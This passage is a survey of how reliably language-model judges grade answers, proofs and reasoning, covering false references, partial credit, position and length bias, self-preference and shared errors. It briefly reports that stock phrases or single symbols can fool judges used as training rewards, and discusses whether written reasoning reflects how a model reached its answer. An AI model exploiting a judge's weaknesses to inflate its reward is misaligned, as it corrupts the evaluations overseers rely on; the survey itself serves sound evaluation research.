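These figures are for the average of the five models' marks. Compared with giving no solution, the correct solution reduced the error by about a third, and the false one more than doubled it. The false solution affected the marking of right answers most, and many received almost no marks because they differed from it. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the average error ranged from 29% to 60% depending on the judge.

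Yeadon and colleagues say that the false solutions left the ranking of answers intact. That is roughly true of the averaged marks, but individual judges did worse. For example, GPT-5.2's correlation with the human marks fell from 0.803 with no solution to 0.640 with a false one. All the answers came from GPT-3.5, so the result does not show that comparisons between models would remain reliable with false references. A stronger model gives more right answers, so it would lose more marks when the reference is false.

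### Why the two results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they define failure differently. When a true answer contradicts a false reference, Lee and colleagues count it as an error if the judge accepts the answer, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error if the judge rejects it. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both rejected most of these true answers, much as the physics judges did. The judges in the first study differed most on false answers that matched the false reference, a case that the physics study didn't separate out.

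Several differences in design may explain the rest. A judge can recall that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but it has to do the calculation to detect a doubled number in a physics solution, and the physics judges had to return a mark without writing out their reasoning. A small numerical change is also harder to notice than a random name, and Lee and colleagues found that judges overrode random references more often than plausible ones. The instructions differed too, since the physics prompt included directions to compare each response with the solution and be strict. The physics judges were also newer, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer models follow references more closely. Because the studies differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters most.

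Even a correct reference can make a judge too lenient. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on records of agents using tools, with and without a reference record of the correct steps. It found 1,322 cases in which a judge given the reference excused a flaw it had caught without it. In some of these, the judge rated the order of the steps as logical because it resembled the reference.

### Incomplete references

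More often, a reference is correct but leaves out other right answers. Feng and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers from an existing dataset that labels answers by whether they agree with a list of references. Two people looked up the facts themselves. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right are incorrect.

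A judge given only the references can't make up for these gaps. On 624 answers that the team used to develop its own method, such a judge accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly where the reference list was incomplete. The same pattern appeared in the legal study, where the official answers were too short.

Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't lead it to retrieve evidence that seems to support that answer. On new answers, it scored right answers too low by an average of 8% of the possible score, compared with 20% for a judge that saw only the references. But it scored wrong answers too high by 7%, compared with 3% for that judge. The new grader is better if both kinds of error matter equally, but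 worse if the main concern is to avoid crediting a model with knowledge it doesn't have.

The missing answers can affect confidence estimates as well as accuracy. The same team used labels from exact matching to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The labels counted many of the model's right answers as wrong, which made it look overconfident. At a threshold of 80% confidence, the chosen rules withheld 57 more right answers out of every 100 than the model's unadjusted confidence did, and only eight more wrong ones. When the team repeated the test on new questions, the overall harm was much smaller and statistically uncertain.

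### Grading without a reference

Without a reference, the judge has to decide for itself whether an answer is right. In the physics study, the judges' marks ranked answers to the school and textbook questions nearly as well without a solution as with one. But on 771 harder questions from Durham University exams, whose solutions aren't public, individual judges' errors averaged 20% to 25% of the available marks, and their rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.69. The university questions also carried more marks and had different human markers, so the judges' weaker physics ability may not be the only reason for the poorer marking.

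These results don't show whether a judge can recognise a right answer to a question that it can't answer itself. A high acceptance rate for right answers isn't enough to show this, because the judge may accept wrong answers almost as often. Suppose a judge fails 100 questions and then grades one right and one wrong answer to each. If it accepts 80 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, it can tell them apart, but if it accepts 80 and 78, it is mostly accepting answers whether or not they are right.

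*Do Before You Judge* (2025) comes closest to this test. It sorts answers by whether they are right and by whether the judge's own answer to the question is right. Judges identified right answers better than wrong ones, which fits a general tendency to accept answers. The paper then had each judge answer first and use its own answer as the reference. The judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. They did worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, because they could now reject right answers for differing from their own wrong ones.

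On the questions they had failed, judges therefore graded answers better when they didn't use their own answers as references. They may have recognised some right answers that they couldn't produce, or they may have accepted most answers. The type of question probably matters, because checking a proposed solution to an equation by substitution is easier than finding the solution, but there is no similar shortcut for checking someone's birthplace from memory. For questions the judge can't answer, a score given without a reference is weak evidence until people have checked how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

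### Claims that a reference can support

With good references, many models can do the comparison about as well as people. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also compared with the references. The average kappa between two people was 0.80, and 27 of the judges, including small open models and large commercial ones, agreed with people about that closely or slightly more. But the people and the judges used the same references, so if a reference was wrong or incomplete, they could agree on the wrong verdict.

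This form of judging gives good evidence that a model can answer questions with short, settled answers, and that it does so much more often than another model. The evidence is strongest when a rule accepts most of the right answers, the judge handles only the remaining answers, and people have checked a sample of its verdicts. It is weaker for long answers, where the judge has to decide how much detail is enough. A matching final answer is not evidence that the steps leading to it were sound.

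Exact percentages and small leads need more caution. The legal judge's score was ten points too low despite 88% agreement, so a lead of two or three points under a similar judge could easily come from one model writing answers closer in length to the official ones. Scores near the top are also hard to interpret. If 5% of a benchmark's references are false and the judge follows them, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the false references.

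The support is weakest when exploiting the judge benefits the judged model, for example because the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which single symbols or stock phrases that usually open a line of reasoning raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. *StudyBench* avoids this risk by using only its fixed rule for training rewards and using the judge only for the final evaluation.

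## Judges of proofs and written reasoning

A judge that marks a proof has to check every step, because one false step can leave the conclusion unproved, whereas a judge that compares two final answers only has to check whether they match. A reference solution makes marking easier, but the judge still has to check the steps, because a valid proof may take a different route from the reference and a proof that resembles the reference may still have a gap. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong assertion, the rest of an argument can be locally valid, with no surface sign of the error.

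### A flawed proof that reads well

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from a solution to an olympiad problem. In simplified form, it concerns an endless list of numbers in which each number is the average of the next k. The solution tries to show that the list must settle towards a constant:

1. Such lists are built from powers 1, r, r², r³ and so on, where r solves the equation r + r² + … + rᵏ = k.
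2. One solution is r = 1, which gives a constant list. No other number of size 1 works, because k terms of size 1 add up to k only if they all equal 1. (Some solutions are complex numbers, so "size" means distance from zero.)
3. All the other solutions are therefore smaller than 1 in size.
4. Powers of such numbers shrink towards zero, so in the long run only the constant part remains.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are fine. Step 3 doesn't follow, because step 2 ruled out only numbers of size exactly 1. When k is 2, the equation is r + r² = 2, and r = −2 solves it. The list 1, −2, 4, −8, ... obeys the rule, since 1 is the average of −2 and 4, but it doesn't converge. The other solutions are in fact all larger than 1 in size, the opposite of what step 3 claims, because k terms smaller than 1 in size can't add up to k.

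A fluent reader could easily pass step 3, because it comes straight after a correct argument for a very similar claim. The conclusion doesn't reveal the error either, because it is correct. In the olympiad problem, the list consists of the differences between neighbouring terms in a sequence of positive integers, and those differences are constant. Wider and wider swings would eventually push the integers below zero, so a careful author could probably repair the proof. But the written proof doesn't contain that argument, and the marker has to decide how many marks to deduct for the gap.

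Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked experts to separate fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because the first error in a model's proof is often minor. By contrast, under one prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the judge must stop at the first step that is wrong or unjustified, so it may fail a proof over an error that an expert would consider recoverable.

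### Model graders at the olympiads

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested model graders on proofs written for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Eleven models attempted every problem four times. Four people with olympiad experience marked the proofs, with two markers per problem. Three models then marked the same proofs using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof.

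| Grader | Average total for the four best models, out of 42 | Average total for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The greatest inflation was in o3-mini's marks for its own proofs, which averaged 19.5 points, while people's marks averaged 0.9. The ratio is about 22, partly because 0.9 is close to zero. o3-mini raised the best model's total only from 12.6 to 18.4. This unevenness did more damage than the generosity, because it nearly erased a gap of 8.5 points between the two groups. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which people had given 1.2 points.

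According to Petrov and colleagues, the three model graders often awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. People who checked the proofs found that flawed logic was the most common failing, and that the models writing them often called a crucial step trivial instead of proving it. The newest grader, o4-mini, came closest to the human marks, though it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

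Later that year, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reported much closer agreement with experts. Its IMO-ProofBench benchmark has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a reference solution and marking guidelines with each proof. It marked 840 proofs by 14 public models, and the average marks it gave each model correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. These systems may have been closer to one another in ability, which would lower the correlation even if the grader were equally accurate.

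Luong and colleagues still used human marks for all their main results on proofs. Their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. They also had five models sort 1,000 individual proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, this time without references or guidelines. The best model chose the right category for 54% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for guessing.

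### Why averages can be right when single marks are wrong

The high correlations are between averages over 30 proofs, which hide errors on single proofs. Suppose a grader's marks typically differ from the experts' by two points out of seven, and are too high as often as too low. Over 30 proofs, the typical error in the average falls to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' is 1/√(1 + 0.37²), or about 0.94.

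Marks from a grader like this are good evidence that one model writes better proofs than another, but poor evidence that a particular model proved a particular theorem, because that claim depends on a single mark. The calculation assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on which model wrote the proof. In the study by Petrov and colleagues, the errors did depend on the model, so averaging more of o3-mini's marks wouldn't have restored the lost gap.

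### Derived rubrics and partial credit

Much of the difficulty in grading proofs lies in giving partial credit. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected 385 model-written proofs for problems from two 2025 olympiads, leaving out most of those marked zero so that they wouldn't dominate the set. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list each proof's errors and give a mark from 0 to 7. In a single call without a reference solution, it could separate complete proofs from the rest, but it almost never gave fewer than three points. Its mark was within one point of the human mark for 32% of the proofs, compared with 56% if every proof had been given the most common mark.

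They then split the grading into five stages. The model groups known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the proof, breaks that group's solution into its main steps, divides seven points among them, and marks the proof against the resulting rubric. The table gives the results for the most accurate version. Weighted kappa penalises large differences between marks more than small ones.

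| What the grader used | Average error in points | Weighted kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 0.36 |
| Similar reference solution added | 2.27 | 0.42 |
| Rubric derived from the reference | 1.26 | 0.73 |

The reference alone hardly helped on these proofs, though it helped more on a second set of 90. Averaging several calls didn't consistently improve most versions of the method, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, a rubric isn't always enough, since the graders that inflated the olympiad scores had one written by people.

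*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported a harder test, which used 48 flawed proofs made by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad. The errors were meant to lose a chosen number of points. Two experts marked the proofs and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, every model in the main comparison stayed below 0.70. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

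Ospanov and colleagues also proposed MABGrader, in which the model first writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair the defences are over several rounds, returning most often to the marks that still look promising. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised weighted kappa to 0.63, from 0.46 with the better of the usual prompts and a majority vote. But the model with the highest kappa, 0.66, had already reached that value with a majority vote.

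The planted errors are probably harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, because the proofs otherwise follow a correct solution. Kappa also depends on how the marks are distributed. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that graders got worse after Mahdavi and colleagues reached 0.73. Forty-eight proofs are too few to measure the remaining gap to the experts precisely.

### Pass or fail

Many benchmarks only require a judgment of whether a proof is acceptable, but even that is slow for human graders. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run a test of AI on new research problems, calls grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

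In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution and counted six or seven points as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Two much cheaper open models did about as well. These rates look less impressive given that a judge would score 71.5% by failing every proof, but kappa was still 0.65 to 0.72.

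Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs this rule passed. The rule passed only about 7% of the wrong proofs, but the set had nearly twice as many wrong proofs as right ones. It also rejected 22% of the proofs that human graders had passed.

Judges do much worse on advanced mathematics without a reference. Kong and colleagues tested them on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation agreed with the experts' account of the error.

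| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Error rates like these can change a benchmark's conclusion. If a model writes 100 proofs and 20 are valid, then at the rates in the table GPT-5.5 would accept 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 69. If a second model writes 100 proofs and 90 are valid, Opus would accept 93, so a true lead of 70 points would shrink to 24. The distortion should be smaller on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts across repeated gradings.

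Evidence from research-level mathematics supports the same conclusion. For *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted. They confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs, depending on which model wrote them. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 10 to 20 proofs.

In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory, a judge put GPT-5's accuracy on one group of proofs at 82%, and experts put it at 81%. But on one topic, the experts mainly attributed the models' errors to hallucination, while the judge attributed the same errors to a wrong algorithm. The judge's accuracy figure is good evidence of how often GPT-5 succeeds, but its error labels are weaker evidence of why models fail.

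The newest graders in these studies come fairly close to people on pass-or-fail decisions about olympiad proofs when they have a reference. They are further behind on partial credit, and further still on advanced proofs without a reference. Some tests avoid the problem by using statements that can't be proved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which prompts models to prove statements that are meant to be false. If a statement is in fact false, any proof of it must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model offered one.

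### How visible reasoning sways a judge

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can show this chain to the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how this affects the judge's decisions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judges without a reference answer then decided whether each answer was right, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning as well.

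Overall, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when judging them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, down from 43.0% to 18.8%. The table shows the results as error rates for wrong and right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
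| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost any answer that came with an explanation. Claude used the reasoning to catch most of the wrong answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones, perhaps because their reasoning contained mistakes. A judge asked only about the answer should accept a right answer even if the reasoning is poor.

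Presentation influenced even the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so judges that think before answering may be harder to sway.

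### Finding false and missing steps

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests how well judges check the steps of a solution. It started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model then replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

Judges that saw only the altered step and the steps before it detected the fault in 83% to 95% of cases, but they also flagged 10% to 30% of the original, correct steps. Judges that saw the whole solution named the exact faulty step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. Some increase in false alarms is expected, since a longer solution has more steps that a judge could wrongly flag. At these rates, though, a judge's report of an error somewhere in a solution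 is weak evidence that there is one.

Judges scored solutions with missing steps too highly. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, which removed at most six of the 13 steps in a solution of median length. The judges' average score for completeness stayed at around 3 out of 4. The size of the error is uncertain, partly because a competent reader can fill in some of the gaps. The reference scores also came from GPT-4.1, which was one of the judges, although it could see which steps were missing when it produced them.

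Several judges together can find more faults than one. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which each judge lists the defects it finds and the steps where they occur. The judges then debate these defects under a moderator that never sees the problem or the solution. The researchers used 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, and people had marked each step of these solutions. The score, out of 100, combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of sound steps not flagged.

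GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Three copies of a cheap open model, acting as jurors, scored 82.3 after a debate, 13 points more than the best copy alone, at about a sixth of the cost of Opus. Simply pooling every defect that any juror reported gave most of the gain. A majority vote did much worse, because jurors rarely cited exactly the same step. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from having more chances to notice a defect. The test checks only the location of a reported defect, so a juror can score well with a wrong explanation.

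The researchers also ran a jury on 1,920 solutions that another model wrote to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The jury flagged at least one defect in 97% of the solutions with wrong answers and in about a third of those with right answers. Some of the defects flagged in solutions with right answers must be false alarms, but others are probably real faults that didn't affect the answer.

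### Three questions about reasoning

A claim that a model "reasons well" can depend on three separate questions:

- Is the final answer right?
- Are the written steps valid, with nothing essential missing?
- Did those steps produce the answer?

A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer through invalid reasoning. Another model might remember the answer from training and then write a valid derivation that played no part in finding it.

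Tu and colleagues tested judges on the first question. C²-Faith, the jury and the studies of proofs all concern the second. Mittal and Arike say they measure "faithfulness", a word many other researchers use for the third question, but their tests check whether steps follow from one another and whether any are missing.

No judge, however capable, can settle the third question from the text alone. Suppose two models return the same solution, word for word, but one worked out the answer through those steps and the other recalled it and added the steps afterwards. The judge receives identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for different verdicts. The text can sometimes be evidence that the steps didn't produce the answer, for example if they lead to 54 and the model answers 56.

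To learn more, researchers have to experiment on the model that wrote the solution. Mittal and Arike cite two approaches. One adds a biasing cue to the question, which can change the model's answer even though its explanation never mentions the cue. The other cuts or corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need those steps to reach it, though it may still have used them the first time. The earlier experiment, in which models gave answers with no working, has the same limit.

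Anyone who proposes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning needs an answer to the third question, but claims about right answers or sound proofs don't depend on it.

### What a formal check establishes

Proof checkers offer a different way to answer the second question. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, an author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. How fluently the proof is written doesn't affect the result. The false step about the powers of r would fail, because no rule leads from "no other solution has size exactly 1" to "all other solutions are smaller than 1". Several of the leading mathematical results that AI systems produced in late 2026 came with proofs that Lean had checked, so readers don't have to rely on a model judge's opinion that they are correct.

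A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and any other assumptions the author made, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For natural numbers, Lean defines 4 − 7 as 0. If someone formalised the olympiad problem with this kind of subtraction, the sequence 9, 7, 4, 4, 4, ... would have constant differences, all equal to zero, and Lean could accept a theorem weaker than the original. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

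A formal check also does not establish that a separate proof in ordinary language is correct, because the prose version may contain a gap that the formal version fills. The check does not show how the model found the proof either, so the third question remains open.

Failure in Lean is much weaker evidence than success. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor error can cause Lean to reject an otherwise valid proof. A model may also understand an argument but be unable to express it in Lean. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes automatic translation from prose into formal language as brittle and extremely challenging. The formal proofs of late 2026 show that models can now write them for at least some research-level results. But when a benchmark asks for proofs in prose and a translation fails to compile, the fault could lie in either the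 proof or the translation.

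## Biases of the judge and errors it shares with the judged model

A model judge's verdict can depend on who wrote an answer and how well it reads, unlike the proof checker Lean's verdict on a proof. It can also depend on which of two answers comes first. Averaging hundreds of grades doesn't remove these biases or the mistakes that the judge and the judged model have in common.

### Order of presentation

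Evaluators test for order bias by showing a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, an unbiased judge would pick the answer shown first 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far their 21 judges differed from 50% on MT-Bench. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

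Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly (its reliability was 0.988), as did Qwen 3 8B, which had the largest order bias. Taking the majority verdict of five runs would therefore mostly reproduce the bias.

A judge with a small overall gap can still reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because favouring the first answer on some pairs offsets favouring the second on others. GPT-4o-mini's gap was only 4.7 points, but it reversed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's reversal rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower reversal rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so a judge's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another.

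The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't establish which answer is better in the tied pairs. Suppose one model's answers are better on 80% of pairs, and the judge chooses by position on 30% of pairs and correctly on the rest. If each pair is judged once in a random order, the better model wins only 71%. With both orders, it wins 56%, loses 14% and ties 30%, so the ratio of wins to losses is the true four to one. In practice, position probably decides the pairs whose answers are closest in quality, where each model is about equally likely to have the better answer. If so, dropping the ties would exaggerate the difference between the models.

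### Length and style

The direct test for length bias is to make an answer longer without improving it, for example by restating each point, and see whether its score rises. Norman and colleagues used an indirect test on MT-Bench, correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. They found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges and concluded that length matters much less than it did in studies from 2023.

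Correlations this low make a strong length bias unlikely in these comparisons, but the test doesn't control for quality. If many of the longer answers were worse, a judge could overrate them and still show no correlation. The correlations are also smaller than chance would usually produce, since two unrelated quantities typically correlate at about 0.02 in either direction over 2,391 comparisons. Judges that mostly agree could all show unusually low correlations by the same chance, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Norman and colleagues used one prompt for pairwise comparisons and warn against assuming that the result holds for other rubrics.

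Where length bias remains, evaluators can adjust for it. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were about as long as its rival's. The adjustment can also remove credit that a longer answer earned by covering more material.

Style includes everything else about how an answer looks and what surrounds it. Researchers can test its effect by changing the presentation and keeping the content the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with judges that picked the better of two pieces of code. They left the code alone and added one of twelve cues to the judge's prompt, such as an appeal to authority, a model's name or distracting material. Several cues moved verdicts towards the option they favoured, so accuracy rose when that option was right and fell when it was wrong. On one task, writing tests for a program, a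 GPT-based judge was right 77.5% of the time without a cue and 62.5% with a distraction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the distraction removed more than half of the judge's advantage over guessing.

Cues in the prompt are easy to remove once someone notices them, but the style of an answer is harder to remove because rewriting every answer in one neutral style can also change what it says.

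### Self-preference

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To check this, researchers need items with known correct answers.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They presented each pair of answers in both orders. The informative cases are those in which exactly one answer is right.

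Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of the comparisons on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Most of this preference was justified. When exactly one answer was right and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the figure was 73%. Stronger models were generally more accurate judges and gave fewer wrong answers, but on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they tended to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong and the other was right.

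The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average of the rates against seven rival models, which were 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of problems.

Chen and colleagues also found that judges defended their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On MATH500, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71% to 56%. A related model trained for long reasoning did so 35% of the time, though it was judging its own answers rather than Qwen2.5-32B's.

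This test does not rule out that the judge favours solutions that reach the same answer it does, whoever wrote them. For example, a judge that gets 12 will tend to favour any solution that arrives at 12. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this using cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured how much less often the judge picked the substitute than its own.

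| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH500 | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across about 37,000 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and more of it tended to remain in larger models. With the control in place, several Qwen models showed more self-preference when they used reasoning, which also casts doubt on the benefit of reasoning.

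The control changes the explanation for these errors but does not remove them. Llama 3.1 70B shows no favouritism on MATH500, yet it picks a wrong answer over a right one 28% of the time. Whether the errors come from favouritism or a lack of knowledge makes little difference to anyone who relies on its grades.

Language models can favor their own outputs even when a rubric's criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether outputs met criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular test. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models.

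That ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made the mistake with other models' code. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. The ratio doesn't separate this effect from self-preference, although Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On the instruction-following criteria, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

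On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of five models did. The panel is an imperfect standard, but four points could change the order of the leading models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

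Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing characters, events and other story elements. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly.

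The researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaving out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points. When the researchers let the effect differ between judges, the average was not significant but the differences between judges were large, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down. The experiment can't detect self-preference that depends on a familiar style, because the selections had no style to recognise.

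Labels had a clearer effect. Selections labelled "your own" received an average rating of about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for those attributed to "another language model". All ten judges favoured the "your own" label, and the true source made almost no difference. Evaluators should therefore keep any hint of authorship out of the prompt. This is easy to do, but it doesn't prevent a judge from favouring a style like its own.

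### Judges related through training data

A judge from a different company avoids direct self-preference, but the judged model may have learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then asked the three large models to compare the trained copies.

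Their score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges pick that student on average. If each of two judges gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. For the Qwen students, the average score over two benchmarks was 27.9% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Mistral students showed the same pattern.

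Both of the high scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may simply have similar preferences. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, not which is closer to the truth. Still, in the pairs with Gemini, which student won depended heavily on which model was the judge. The effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge and was stronger on subjective questions.

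The obvious remedy is to choose a judge that had no part in producing the judged model's training data. A team that trained its own model and kept records can do this easily, but it is much harder for someone comparing commercial models, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

### When both models make the same mistake

A judge without favouritism can still overrate a model that shares its misconceptions. Suppose a judge and a judged model answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and each get 20 wrong. The judge has no reference answers, so it accepts an answer when it matches its own. With only two options, two wrong answers to the same question always match, so the judge accepts the model's answer wherever both are wrong.

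If their errors are independent, the judge is also wrong on 20% of the 20 questions that the judged model gets wrong, so they share four errors. Suppose instead that they share 15.

| | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 | 5 |
| Judged score | 68% | 90% |
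| True score | 80% | 80% |

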